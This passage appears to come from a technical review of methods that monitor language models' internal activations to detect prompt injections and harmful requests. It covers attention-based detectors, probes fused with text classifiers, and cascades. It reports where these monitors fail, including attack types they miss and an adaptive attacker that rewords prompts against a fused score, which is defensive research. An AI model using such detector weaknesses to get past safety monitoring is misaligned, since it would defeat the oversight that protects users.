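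where $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ are the mean and standard deviation of $F_h$ on the normal sentences, and $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the same for the attacked ones. A head with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.04 on normal sentences, and 0.20 and 0.05 on attacked ones, just qualifies, because 0.44 is more than 0.40. With twice the spread it would fail.

The final score, called the focus score, is the average of $F_h$ over the selected heads, and the system raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold. Hung and colleagues call the method training-free because it learns no weights, but it needs those 60 labelled sentences.

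On five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, Attention Tracker had an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 on one benchmark of short prompts and 0.97 to 0.99 on another, deepset. Prompt-Guard, a text classifier from Meta, scored 0.97 and 0.75 on the same benchmarks. Attention Tracker's AUROC depended heavily on which attention heads it used. In Llama-3-8B, its selection rule kept about three of the 1,024 heads (0.3%), and the AUROC on deepset was 0.986. Averaging all the heads gave 0.821, and a stricter rule that kept only about one head gave 0.869.

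Hung and colleagues also found that more successful types of attack drew more attention away from the instruction. Attention weights may therefore reflect how strongly an injection influences the reply, as well as whether one is present.

This kind of detector covers only part of the risk a safety monitor needs to detect, because the focus score depends on a boundary between trusted and untrusted text. If a user openly asks for help with a chemical weapon, the dangerous request is itself the instruction, so a high focus score would not show that the request is safe.

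### Weighting the heads

AI agents read much longer inputs than the prompts in those benchmarks, including bank records, chat logs and other structured results from the tools they use. Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides injections in such results, and on two other datasets built around tools and email. They also proposed a successor, AttnDA, which uses every head and gives each its own weight:

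$$g = \sum_h w_h F_h, \qquad w_h = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_N}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_N^2}$$

The full formula also includes a small constant that keeps the weights stable. A higher $g$ means an injection is more likely. A head gets a large weight if its attention changes a lot under attack and varies little otherwise. If its standard deviations double, its weight falls to a quarter. Like the sum of log-likelihood ratios in the previous section, the formula treats the heads as independent given the label.

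The table gives AUROC scores averaged over the same five models. In the first two score columns, both methods were trained on the synthetic sentences of Hung and colleagues. In the last two, they were trained on a separate part of the dataset that Kawasaki and Lee used for testing.

| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic training | AttnDA, synthetic training | Attention Tracker, matched training | AttnDA, matched training |
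|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool results) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (tool results) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Attention Tracker was close to chance on AgentDojo, even when it chose its heads using AgentDojo data. This is partly because it keeps only heads whose attention to the instruction falls under attack. In Qwen2-1.5B, the only model Kawasaki and Lee examined this way, 42% of heads changed in the opposite direction on AgentDojo. AttnDA can use these heads because its weights can be positive or negative. The sign here comes from how the head itself behaves under attack, whereas the negative weight in the earlier example came from noise shared with another detector.

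With matched training, AttnDA did worse than the plain average on short prompts and emails, and with synthetic training it was still weak on AgentDojo. The AgentDojo AUROC of 0.94 comes from only 51 examples. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.84 to 1.00, and this doesn't include the uncertainty from fitting the weights on so little data.

Kawasaki and Lee then trained each detector on one dataset and tested it on the others. AttnDA's AUROC averaged 0.79 and Attention Tracker's 0.75. A linear probe on the model's last layer averaged 0.58, although it scored between 0.87 and 0.99 on data like its training set. Kawasaki and Lee suggest that attention weights carry less information about particular words, which leaves a classifier with fewer accidental patterns to learn. The probe used a single layer at a single position, so a probe at another layer or position might have transferred better.

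Letting AttnDA model the correlations between heads carries the same danger. When Kawasaki and Lee did this with AgentDojo as the training set, the AUROC for Qwen2-1.5B rose from 0.88 to 0.92 on AgentDojo and from 0.81 to 0.94 on deepset, but fell from 0.86 to 0.51 on emails and from 0.84 to 0.41 on InjecAgent. With hundreds of heads and a few dozen examples, most of the correlations the classifier learns are specific to the training set.

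### Harmful requests in the heads' outputs

Song, Xie and Yin (2026), in *AISA*, read what the heads fetch instead of where they look. For each head they take the weighted average of values at the last token of the prompt, before the final matrix turns it into the head's contribution to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B this is a vector of 128 numbers. They train a separate linear classifier on each head's vector $r_h$:

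$$p_h = \sigma(w_h \cdot r_h + b_h)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The training set has about 8,400 prompts, half of them harmful. Song and colleagues rank the heads by the accuracy of each head's classifier on validation data, keep the best 16, and average the 16 probabilities into one risk score for the prompt. The finished detector has only about 2,000 learned weights. AISA uses the score to push the model's reply towards a refusal, but the score also works as a detector by itself.

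The ranking is essential because heads differ so much. Song and colleagues trained classifiers at 15 points inside each layer of a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned without safety data. The head outputs gave the lowest accuracy of the 15 when averaged over all heads, but the highest when only the best few heads were used. A detector that reads the layer's combined output could in principle find the same signal, but would have to separate it from the other heads' contributions.

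On 13 datasets, AISA averaged 91.9% accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B and 92.1% with Llama-2-13B. GPT-5-mini, which judged the prompts as text, averaged 92.0%, and Meta's small Llama-Prompt-Guard-2 classifier averaged 55%. Five of the datasets come from the same sources as AISA's training data. On the other eight, the Llama-3.1 version averaged 93.1%, and the Llama-2 version and GPT-5-mini both averaged 94.0%.

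AISA was less accurate on some datasets than these averages suggest. On AEGIS-2, a large set of manually labelled prompts, it classified 70% to 75% of prompts correctly, depending on the model, while GPT-5-mini classified 80% correctly. On a mixture of forbidden questions and harmless ones that sound forbidden, the Llama-3.1 version reached 79%, even though it had trained on similar examples, and GPT-5-mini reached 76%. Four of the 13 datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so accuracy on them doesn't measure how well the detector separates the two. Song and colleagues also don't report miss rates at the very low false-positive rates that live traffic requires. AISA reads only the prompt, so it can't detect whether the model went on to help.

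Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, studied whether attention heads still respond to harm when a model answers a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training. They measured how far each head's output at the end of the prompt points along a direction that earlier researchers had linked to refusal. They compared harmful requests that the model refused with jailbroken versions of the same requests that it answered. In Llama-3-8B, 80 of the 416 heads they examined separated harmful from harmless requests and responded to the jailbroken versions much as they did to the refused ones. Another 17, mostly in the middle layers, responded more strongly to the jailbroken versions. A model can therefore comply while some of its heads still respond to harm. The sample was small, with 176 pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B.

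Yin and colleagues used this finding to build a detector without training a classifier. The detector uses labelled examples to find places in the network where activations on harmful and harmless prompts overlap little. For a new prompt, it subtracts the harmless mean from the activation at each of these places and divides by the harmless standard deviation. It then combines the highest values into a score. This takes a single pass through the model. The places aren't limited to the attention heads in the study, so the results don't measure what attention contributes by itself.

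Yin and colleagues tested the detector on ten datasets, each half harmful and half harmless. They used Macro-F1, which gives each class a score that reflects both misses and false positives, then averages the two classes' scores. A perfect score is 1. With Llama-3-8B, the detector's weighted average was 0.888, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard and 0.877 for Qwen3Guard, two dedicated text classifiers. With Llama-2-7B it was 0.752, and with five other models it ranged from 0.798 for Gemma-27B to 0.860 for Qwen-7B. The detector did much better than checking whether the model refused, which scored 0.470 for Gemma-2B, compared with 0.853 for the detector.

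### Attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) compared the same kind of linear probe trained on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs or the residual stream, each time joining the activations from all layers. The probes read activations from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B and scored whole exchanges about biological or chemical weapons. The researchers measured performance with log-space AUROC, which covers false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

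In biology, attention outputs were the best source on two of the three models, beating the residual stream by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.4 points on Gemma. On Qwen, attention outputs beat the residual stream by about 3 points, but MLP outputs beat it by 3.6. In chemistry, MLP outputs were best on all three models. They beat the residual stream by 12 points on Llama, 6.6 on Qwen and 10.9 on Gemma, and they beat attention outputs by up to 9.8 points.

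The smaller differences may be noise. On the chemistry data, the same probe's score on Llama had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, larger than attention's 1.5-point lead in biology. He and colleagues also report the comparison on test data, so a developer who uses these results to pick the best source for each subject should expect a somewhat smaller gain on new data. The differences in chemistry are too large for either problem to explain.

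The residual stream probably does worse because a probe on it reads only the running total of everything the attention and MLP layers add. A small, useful contribution from one layer can get lost among larger ones, and a linear probe can't always recover the separate terms of a sum. He and colleagues did not test this explanation. Both attention outputs and MLP outputs are worth trying as sources.

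### Five internal methods on the same injections

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five internal methods on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. Each model received 2,000 prompts with injections and 1,000 harmless ones, all in a template that marked the trusted task and the external content. A language model then judged whether each reply materially followed the injected instruction. Quoting the instruction, warning about it or refusing it didn't count. By this standard, 800 injections succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

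The five methods read different things:

- Attention Tracker measures attention to the trusted task, using 19 heads on Qwen and 12 on Gemma.
- PIShield is a linear probe on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. It learns to tell prompts with injections from clean ones.
- The exposure probe also reads the residual stream just before the reply. It learns from AgentDojo transcripts whether an agent's latest tool result contained an injection.
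- The role-confusion probe measures how closely the model's activations on the untrusted text resemble those for a system message, which has more authority. It reads activations on their way into an MLP layer.
- J-lens translates residual-stream vectors into words that the model may be about to use, and a classifier looks for words such as "fraud" and "injection". It also reads the first 20 tokens of the reply, so this version can't act before generation starts.

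The table shows each method's AUROC for distinguishing injections from harmless prompts, first for all injections and then separately for those that succeeded and those that failed.

| Method | Qwen, all | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, all | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
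| Role-confusion probe | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.711 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

On Qwen, Attention Tracker and PIShield have nearly equal overall scores (0.794 and 0.793), but Attention Tracker is much better at detecting injections that succeed, and PIShield at detecting those that fail. For each of the five methods, the group of attacks it detects better is the same on both models.

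Gupta and Tembey suggest that the methods measure two different events. PIShield and J-lens detect signs of an injection, which may be strongest when the injection is blatant and the model can easily reject it. Attention Tracker detects when the untrusted text is influencing the reply. The model has to draw information from an injected instruction to follow it, and the attention weights partly reflect this.

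The exposure probe reads the residual stream and also does better on successful attacks, so the results don't prove that attention layers show whether an attack succeeded while the residual stream shows whether an injection is present. What a probe is trained to predict also matters. Gupta and Tembey cite a project called BASIS, whose probe for the presence of an injection had a perfect AUROC on six models but only 0.707 at telling successful attacks from failed ones. A probe trained to predict success reached 0.953.

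The successful and failed injections may also differ in wording, length or type. To get more successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that all included the same added directive. These stronger versions make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma but only 7% on Qwen. Gupta and Tembey also had to adapt several methods to fit the only template they tested, so the ranking could change in other settings.

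### What the comparison suggests for fusion

Gupta and Tembey didn't combine any of the five scores. Their results suggest that a combination could help, because Attention Tracker and PIShield are weak on different attacks. The bell-curve model from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the possible gain. Suppose the two scores on Qwen have the same spread for attacks and harmless prompts, and are independent within each group. Their equally weighted sum would then have an AUROC of about 0.92 on successful injections and 0.89 on failed ones, or 0.90 overall, compared with 0.79 for either method alone. If the scores had a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the overall AUROC would be about 0.86.

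The calculation also shows that the sum does worse on successful injections than Attention Tracker alone, which has an AUROC of 0.949. Even the best weights for that group would raise the AUROC only to about 0.953 if the scores were independent. An operator who cares only about successful attacks would therefore gain little from adding PIShield, while one who also wants to find people attempting attacks would gain much more. The labels used to fit the weights have to match what the operator wants to detect.

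The same reasoning applies to an internal detector and an output classifier, although this is again an inference. An output classifier can detect from the reply whether the model followed a harmful instruction, so its evidence may overlap with Attention Tracker's. Attention Tracker would still have the advantage of producing its score before the reply begins. A detector of attempted attacks would add different information, but it could also raise the combined score for attacks that the model had refused.

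None of these figures shows how a combination would perform at the strict thresholds that real traffic requires.

### The cost of reading attention weights

The focus score often requires extra computation in modern systems, although Hung and colleagues describe it as needing essentially none because the model computes attention weights anyway. Optimised attention code computes the weighted averages in small pieces and discards the weights as it goes, so it never returns the full set. Gupta and Tembey had to run Attention Tracker with slower, standard code, known as eager attention, which keeps the weights.

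The full set of attention weights is large because each head has a weight for every pair of tokens. Qwen2-1.5B has 336 heads, so a prompt of 2,048 tokens produces about 1.4 billion weights, and doubling the prompt's length quadruples the total. Kawasaki and Lee measured a rise in peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes at this length, while a classifier that read hidden states needed 2.2 gigabytes. The extra running time was only a few milliseconds, so memory was the main problem. Memory use would be a worse problem for agents with long inputs.

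Most of this overhead is avoidable in principle. Attention Tracker and AttnDA use only the weights from the last token, which come to about 690,000 numbers in the same example. A system could let the optimised code run as usual and recompute just those weights from the stored queries and keys. Kawasaki and Lee propose a version that keeps only the last row of weights, but they haven't built it.

A model's design can also limit which attention data a detector can read. Qwen3.6-35B mixes different types of layer, and only every fourth layer provides full attention weights. Attention outputs are easier to collect, because even optimised code has to pass them on to the rest of the network. A detector like AISA therefore avoids the memory problem and is simpler to add to a system that already runs a probe.

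## Experiments that average probe and classifier scores

The most direct test of merging an internal score with a text classifier's score is in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026). Cunningham and colleagues averaged the logits of a probe and an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt along with the reply, then measured how many attacks still succeeded. The probe reads the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, joined into one long vector, so the experiment doesn't isolate the attention layers.

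If those activations are residual-stream vectors, as in most probes, a linear probe on all layers can recover what each block added by subtracting one layer's vector from the next. But it can't separate the attention layer's contribution from the MLP layer's.

### Training a probe on whole-exchange labels

The probe has to produce a score at every token, because the system may need to stop a reply halfway through. But each training exchange has only one label, for whether it contains harm anywhere. If developers copied that label to every token, the probe would learn to score the innocent opening of a harmful exchange as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to ordinary training to deal with this.

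At token $t$ the probe computes a raw logit $z_t = W \cdot \psi_t + b$, where $\psi_t$ is the joined vector of activations. The first change is to replace each raw logit with the mean of the latest 16:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

If 15 tokens have logits of −4 and one has a logit of 12, the mean is −3, so the spike doesn't raise an alarm. Sixteen tokens in a row with logits of 2 have a mean of 2, which might raise one. Cunningham and colleagues tried windows from 1 to 64 tokens and got the best results at around 16.

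The second change concerns the loss, the number that training tries to make small. Ordinary training adds up the loss at every position equally. Cunningham and colleagues weight the positions by their own scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge 16} w_t\,\ell(y,\bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s\ge 16} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

Here $y$ is the exchange's label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The temperature $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. A very small $\tau$ puts almost all the weight on the highest-scoring position, and a very large one weights all positions almost equally. The experiment used $\tau = 1$.

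For example, if an exchange had three scored positions with smoothed logits of −4, −2 and 3, their weights would be about 0.001, 0.007 and 0.992.

| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.06 | 0.07 |
| Harmless | 1.06 | 3.03 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe has worked well, giving low scores to the first two positions and a high score when the harm appeared. Equal weights still produce a large loss, because the label "harmful" also applies to the first two positions. The softmax weights almost ignore those positions. If the exchange is harmless, the score of 3 is a false alarm, and the softmax weights make its contribution to the loss nearly three times as large as equal weights do. This matches how the system works in use, where one flag is enough to cut off a reply.

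Two exchanges that start with the same harmless chemistry questions illustrate the argument for the weighting. Only the first continues to a question about a weapon. The model processes text from left to right, so the activations over the shared opening are identical, and the probe must give it the same score in both exchanges. With equal weights, the two exchanges pull this score in opposite directions during training until it settles at a probability of 0.5, which is far too high for harmless questions. With softmax weights, the dangerous ending gets nearly all the weight in the first exchange, so the probe can score the opening low in both.

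Weighting positions by their scores works only once the probe can find the dangerous part. The weights always add up to 1, so if every position in a harmful exchange scores about −4, they all get equal weight and training raises all their scores. Once one passage scores higher than the rest, it gets most of the weight, and training raises the opening's scores less and less.

Weighting positions by how confident the probe is in either direction would not solve the problem. In the example, a softmax over the absolute values of the logits would put about two thirds of the weight on the −4, which would penalize the probe for correctly treating the opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues also tried using the highest probability so far as the prediction for the whole exchange, but this performed worse than their own loss. It resembles how a streaming system works, but only the highest-scoring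 token provides a training signal, which can make training difficult.

The probe let through the most attacks with neither change, fewer with one, and the fewest with both. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a monthly research review, reports that dropping either change roughly triples attack success.

When the probe is running, a moving average takes the place of the 16-token window:

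$$m_t = a\,z_t + (1-a)\,m_{t-1}$$

With the moving average, the system stores only one number per conversation instead of the last 16 logits. At an illustrative value of $a = 2/17$, the tokens in the moving average are on average as old as those in the window. If the raw logits jump from a steady −4 to a steady 2, the moving average rises above zero at the ninth token and the window average at the eleventh. Smoothing therefore causes a short delay, during which a few more words reach the user. Cunningham and colleagues didn't try the moving average in training, so the probe is trained with the window average but runs with the moving average.

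### The averaging experiment

The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues included only red-teamers whose exchanges had never been used in classifier training, because one attacker's prompts tend to resemble each other and a detector trained on some of them can more easily detect the rest.

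A language model graded each complete reply against a rubric, and extra filters removed refusals. An attack counted as successful if the reply was harmful and the detector never flagged it. Each detector and each pair had its own threshold, set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

The experiments compared the probe with two text classifiers, both exchange classifiers. Anthropic fine-tuned the "small" one from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the "extra-small" one from an internal model about a third of that size. The probe let through fewer attacks than the extra-small classifier and almost matched the small one. Its attack success rate was about 1.4% when it read all layers, and higher when it read every second or fourth layer. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. The WildChat threshold doesn't correct for this, because most WildChat users aren't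 asking about laboratory work.

Cunningham and colleagues then took a weighted average of the logits for each pair of detectors. The probe and the small classifier together let through substantially fewer attacks than either alone. They also outperformed the small and extra-small classifiers combined, even though that pair takes more compute to run. Combining two text classifiers was only modestly better than using one. The paper shows these comparisons in charts without printing the values, so the size of the gain is hard to state precisely. For both pairs that included the probe, equal weights came close to the best result. The monthly review lists weights of 0.55 and 0.45 for this experiment, but those are from Anthropic's later production system.

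To find out why the probe was the better addition, Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly the detectors ranked the red-team exchanges. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each score with its rank and then computes an ordinary correlation. The rankings from the probe and the small classifier were less correlated than those from the two text classifiers. Anthropic describes the probe and the external classifier as complementary on this basis.

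The workshop paper *Activation Monitoring* had already reported in 2024 that the errors of probes were uncorrelated with those of text classifiers, and suggested using the two together. It also found probes competitive with text classifiers and more robust under attack. The later result shows only a lower correlation, which can still be well above zero, but it is more useful to a developer because it includes the performance of the combined score.

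### How the threshold decides one case

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2 and the classifier gives it −1. With equal weights the combined logit is

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0.5$$

A score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.62. The system compares the score itself, rather than the probability, with a threshold that depends on the scores of harmless conversations.

If each detector's logits for harmless conversations follow a normal distribution with a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 2, either detector alone needs a threshold of about 0.2 to flag 0.1% of them. At that threshold, the probe would flag the exchange and the classifier would pass it.

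The average of the two has a narrower curve, because a harmless conversation that happens to score high with one detector often scores lower with the other. If the two detectors' scores on harmless conversations have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold for the average drops to about −0.6. The exchange's combined score of 0.5 is lower than its probe score but well above this threshold. Much of the benefit of averaging comes from the drop in the threshold.

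If the classifier's logit is −4 instead of −1, the average is −1 and the system passes the exchange, although the probe alone would have flagged it. If the two detectors' scores on harmless exchanges were independent, the threshold would be about −1.6 and the system would flag the exchange. The decision for a given pair of scores therefore depends on how the detectors behave on harmless exchanges.

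The right threshold also depends on the kind of traffic. On a platform for chemists, harmless scores might centre on −4 instead of −6. The threshold for the average would then have to rise to about 1.4 to keep the false-positive rate at 0.1%, and the original exchange, at 0.5, would not be flagged.

The choice of weights makes less difference here. With 60% of the weight on the probe, the combined score is 0.8, and with 40% it is 0.2. Both scores are above the threshold, which stays close to −0.6, so the decision is the same. This assumes that the two logits are on the same scale.

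### Doubts about the result

Cunningham and colleagues chose each pair's weight to minimise attack success on the test set itself. The weights they tried included using either detector alone, so the best weight could not do worse on that data than the better detector. Choosing weights this way could partly explain a modest gain, like that of the two text classifiers. It's a poor explanation for the probe's larger gain, because equal weights did almost as well as the best ones, and a developer could have picked equal weights without seeing any data.

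The probe was a stronger detector than the extra-small classifier, so it might have been a better partner for the small classifier even if its mistakes overlapped just as much with the small classifier's. A separate validation set would not fix this problem with the comparison between pairs. The bell-curve model from earlier in the report illustrates how much a partner's strength could matter. In one example, a detector misses 2.8% of harm at a 0.1% false-positive rate, and its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with its partner's. With the best weights, an equally strong partner reduces the misses to about 0.4%, while a partner that misses 18% on its own reduces them only to about 1.4%.

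The rank correlations help to distinguish how strong a detector is from how much it overlaps with another. A weak detector has noisy scores, so it would normally agree less with a strong detector. The extra-small classifier was weaker than the probe but still agreed more with the small classifier, which suggests that the probe detects different things from the classifiers. But a rank correlation covers the whole range of scores, so it can be low because two detectors rank hundreds of obvious attacks differently, even if both miss the same few difficult ones.

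Some of what the probe added may have come from the text classifier that labelled its training data, rather than from information hidden in the activations. That classifier, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, supplied "soft" labels, which are probabilities between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that hard yes-or-no labels from their synthetic data gave similar performance, which makes this explanation less likely. The gain may also come from combining two different models, since the probe reads activations from Sonnet 4 and the small classifier is a version of Haiku 4.5. A cleaner control would average the small classifier's scores with those of a text classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4. If that pair did as well as the one with the probe, the gain would come from using a second, different model, though the probe would still need far less compute.

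The 1.4% is also based on few successful attacks, about 100 if it applies to all 7,000 exchanges. With that count, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 1.1% to 1.7%, and the true uncertainty is larger because many exchanges came from the same people. The probe's miss rate could also be higher than 1.4%. If the model gave a harmful reply in only a fifth of the exchanges, 100 successes would mean that the probe missed about 7% of the harmful replies. The test also gave full credit for a flag at any point in the reply, even near the end, when a user might already have most of the answer. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may make attack success look too low.

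All of the attacks concerned weapons of mass destruction, a subject with a distinctive vocabulary and a fairly clear line between acceptable and unacceptable help. The experiment provides no evidence about fraud, self-harm or hacking, where a request that is routine from one person can be dangerous from another.

The attacks were also fixed in advance, so the red-teamers could not see the averaged score and adjust their prompts. If they had been working against text classifiers, as in Anthropic's earlier campaigns, their prompts would contain many tricks for fooling text classifiers and few for fooling a probe. The probe would then look better than it would against people trying to get past it. In its 2025 study of classifiers that need less compute, Anthropic recommended adaptive red-teaming before relying on the study's test results, and the same advice applies here. The production system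 that grew out of this experiment did later face live attackers.

### Fusing two internal views

Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, did not use the test attacks to choose their weights, though they fused a different pair of signals. Their detector, ReFuse, is for diffusion language models. These models start with a reply made up entirely of blanks, called mask tokens, and fill in many at a time over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Every position in the reply therefore has activations before the model has chosen any words.

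ReFuse consists of two linear probes on the model's final layer. The prompt-view probe uses the average activation over the prompt. The response-view probe uses the average over the blank positions of the reply, just before the model starts to fill them in, so its input contains no response text. The system has no text classifier. ReFuse is therefore evidence that two signals from inside one model can complement each other, but only indirect evidence about combining a probe with an output classifier.

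Hazimeh and colleagues trained both probes on 2,048 plain requests, half of them harmful. They then combined the probabilities $p_P$ from the prompt view and $p_R$ from the response view:

$$s = \lambda p_P + (1-\lambda)p_R$$

The system refuses the request if $s$ reaches a threshold. To set $\lambda$ and the threshold, Hazimeh and colleagues tried a grid of values on a validation split of the training data and picked values that balanced missing harm against refusing harmless requests. They used these values in every test.

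The table gives results for LLaDA-8B, one of the three models tested. The first column of numbers shows the average over nine sets of harmful prompts, and the next three cover individual attacks. PAIR uses a language model to reword a request, ReNeLLM nests it inside an innocent-looking task, and DIJA mixes text with mask tokens so that the model completes a harmful passage. XSTest contains harmless prompts that sound unsafe.

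| Detector | Average attack success | PAIR | ReNeLLM | DIJA | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 100% | 100% | 97.1% | 12.2% |
| Prompt view | 11.3% | 1.7% | 23.3% | 63.4% | 12.2% |
| Response view | 11.6% | 30.0% | 39.4% | 6.3% | 20.0% |
| Either flags | 3.7% | 1.7% | 18.9% | 6.3% | 20.0% |
| ReFuse | 3.3% | 0.6% | 14.4% | 8.6% | 15.6% |

The two probes are about equally good on average but weak on different attacks, which is when fusion helps most. Refusing whenever either probe flags a prompt gives almost all of the improvement over a single probe. Averaging adds a further 0.4 percentage points, or about seven attacks out of some 1,600. Averaging has a clearer advantage on XSTest, where ReFuse refused 28 of 180 harmless prompts and the either-flags rule refused 36.

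Averaging can do better on both counts because it favors requests that both probes score fairly high, as in the earlier bell-curve comparison. Suppose each probe alone flags at 0.5, and the equally weighted average flags at 0.4. A request that scores 0.45 with both probes gets past the either-flags rule, but the average catches it. A request that scores 0.55 with one and 0.05 with the other triggers the either-flags rule, while its average is only 0.30. Averaging has a disadvantage on DIJA, where the prompt view detects almost nothing and its low scores pull the average for some attacks below the threshold. ReFuse did slightly worse there than the response view alone.

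ReFuse's results were weaker on Dream-7B, another diffusion model. ReNeLLM succeeded 88.9% of the time against the prompt view, 100% against the response view, and 87.2% against ReFuse. Weighting the two probes' scores can't help much when neither probe detects the attack. ReFuse also refused slightly more of the XSTest prompts on this model than the either-flags rule did.

Hazimeh and colleagues averaged probabilities, whereas Anthropic averaged logits. *HEDGE* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, prefers logits because an average of probabilities can hide how strongly the detectors disagree. For example, logits of 8 and −1 have almost the same mean probability as logits of 3 and −1 (0.63 and 0.61), but the mean logits are 3.5 and 1. Neither Anthropic's experiment nor ReFuse compares the two kinds of average on the same data, so it's unclear how much the choice matters for language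 models.

ReFuse needs some extra computation. The blank reply is part of normal generation, but the prompt view requires a separate pass over the prompt alone. A version that took both scores from a single pass had an average attack success rate of 4.2% and refused 4.6% of ordinary science, maths and coding questions, compared with 0.7% when the passes were separate.

Hazimeh and colleagues also tested an attacker that adapts to the fused score. They gave a version of PAIR the score after each attempt so that it could reword the request to lower it. With nine rounds of rewording, it found at least one successful version for 11.1% of the harmful goals. Ordinary PAIR succeeded 0.6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the adaptive attacker had many tries at each goal, but they show that good results on fixed attacks guarantee little against adaptive ones. The attacker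 in this test saw only the score, and an attacker who could also compute how each word affects the probes would have a more powerful method.

### Attention layers alone

A literature search found no experiment that combines a signal taken only from attention layers with an output classifier's score. The closest work it found is *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), which takes two scores from inside a model. The "perception" score comes from what selected attention layers add to the residual stream, and the "decision" score comes from what the subsequent MLP layers add. The paper separates the two because it found that attention layers mostly help recognize harm, while MLP layers mostly help prepare a refusal.

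The method chooses layers separately for each model, using 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts built on the same templates. For the perception score, it chooses attention layers where a probe separates harmful from harmless prompts better than chance. Only the perception score would be a candidate for the missing experiment, because the decision score concerns whether the model is about to refuse, which an output classifier can usually detect from the reply.

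A direct test would train one probe on attention outputs and another on the residual stream, average each with the same output classifier, and compare how much harm each pair misses at the same false-positive rate. In the bell-curve model, if the output classifier alone misses 2.8% of harm at a 0.1% false-positive rate, averaging it with a probe that misses 8% alone and has a correlation of 0.7 with the classifier lowers the miss rate to about 1.8%. Using a probe that misses 18% alone but has a correlation of 0.3 lowers it to about 0.5%. An attention probe could therefore miss more harm than a residual-stream probe when each is used alone, and still be the better one to combine with the classifier.

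Anthropic's experiment also does not show how much a probe adds to a classifier that reads only the reply. That classifier does not read the prompt that explains a disguise like "food flavorings", but the model's activations during the reply depend on that prompt. Adding a probe might well help more than it did with an exchange classifier, although the combined system would start from a weaker text score.

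## Experiments that pass only uncertain cases to a second classifier

Averaging the two scores requires running the text classifier on every exchange. A cascade avoids most of that computation by scoring every exchange with the probe and running the text classifier only when the probe's score is inconclusive. This is still a form of fusion, because a decision can depend on both detectors, but most decisions depend on the probe alone.

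### Two ways to escalate

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a rule with two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, on the probe's score $z$:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{clear} & \text{if } z \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the second classifier's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < z < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } z \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

In the middle band, the second classifier's result replaces the probe's. Anthropic's variant, from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, has a single threshold. When the probe's score is above it, the system sends the case to the text classifier and averages the two logits. Otherwise, it uses only the probe's score.

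The table applies both rules to four invented exchanges. Escalation starts at a probe logit of −2, and the upper threshold is 4. The system flags an exchange when the classifier's logit (first rule) or the average (second rule) is above 0.

| Probe logit | Classifier logit | Two thresholds, verdict replaced | One threshold, logits averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 6 | Clear, probe alone | Clear, probe alone |
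| −1 | 0.5 | Flag | Clear (−0.25) |
| 1 | −0.5 | Clear | Flag (0.25) |
| 5 | −7 | Flag, probe alone | Clear (−1) |

In the last row, the two-threshold rule skips the call to the second classifier because the probe's score is decisive enough. Anthropic's rule always runs the second classifier before refusing, which is safer for harmless users if the probe sometimes gives them very high scores. Averaging requires a score from the second classifier, but the language models in the Google study returned only a verdict.

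### What a cascade costs

If the probe costs $C_1$ per token, the text classifier costs $C_2$, and the system escalates a share $f$ of the traffic, the average cost is

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

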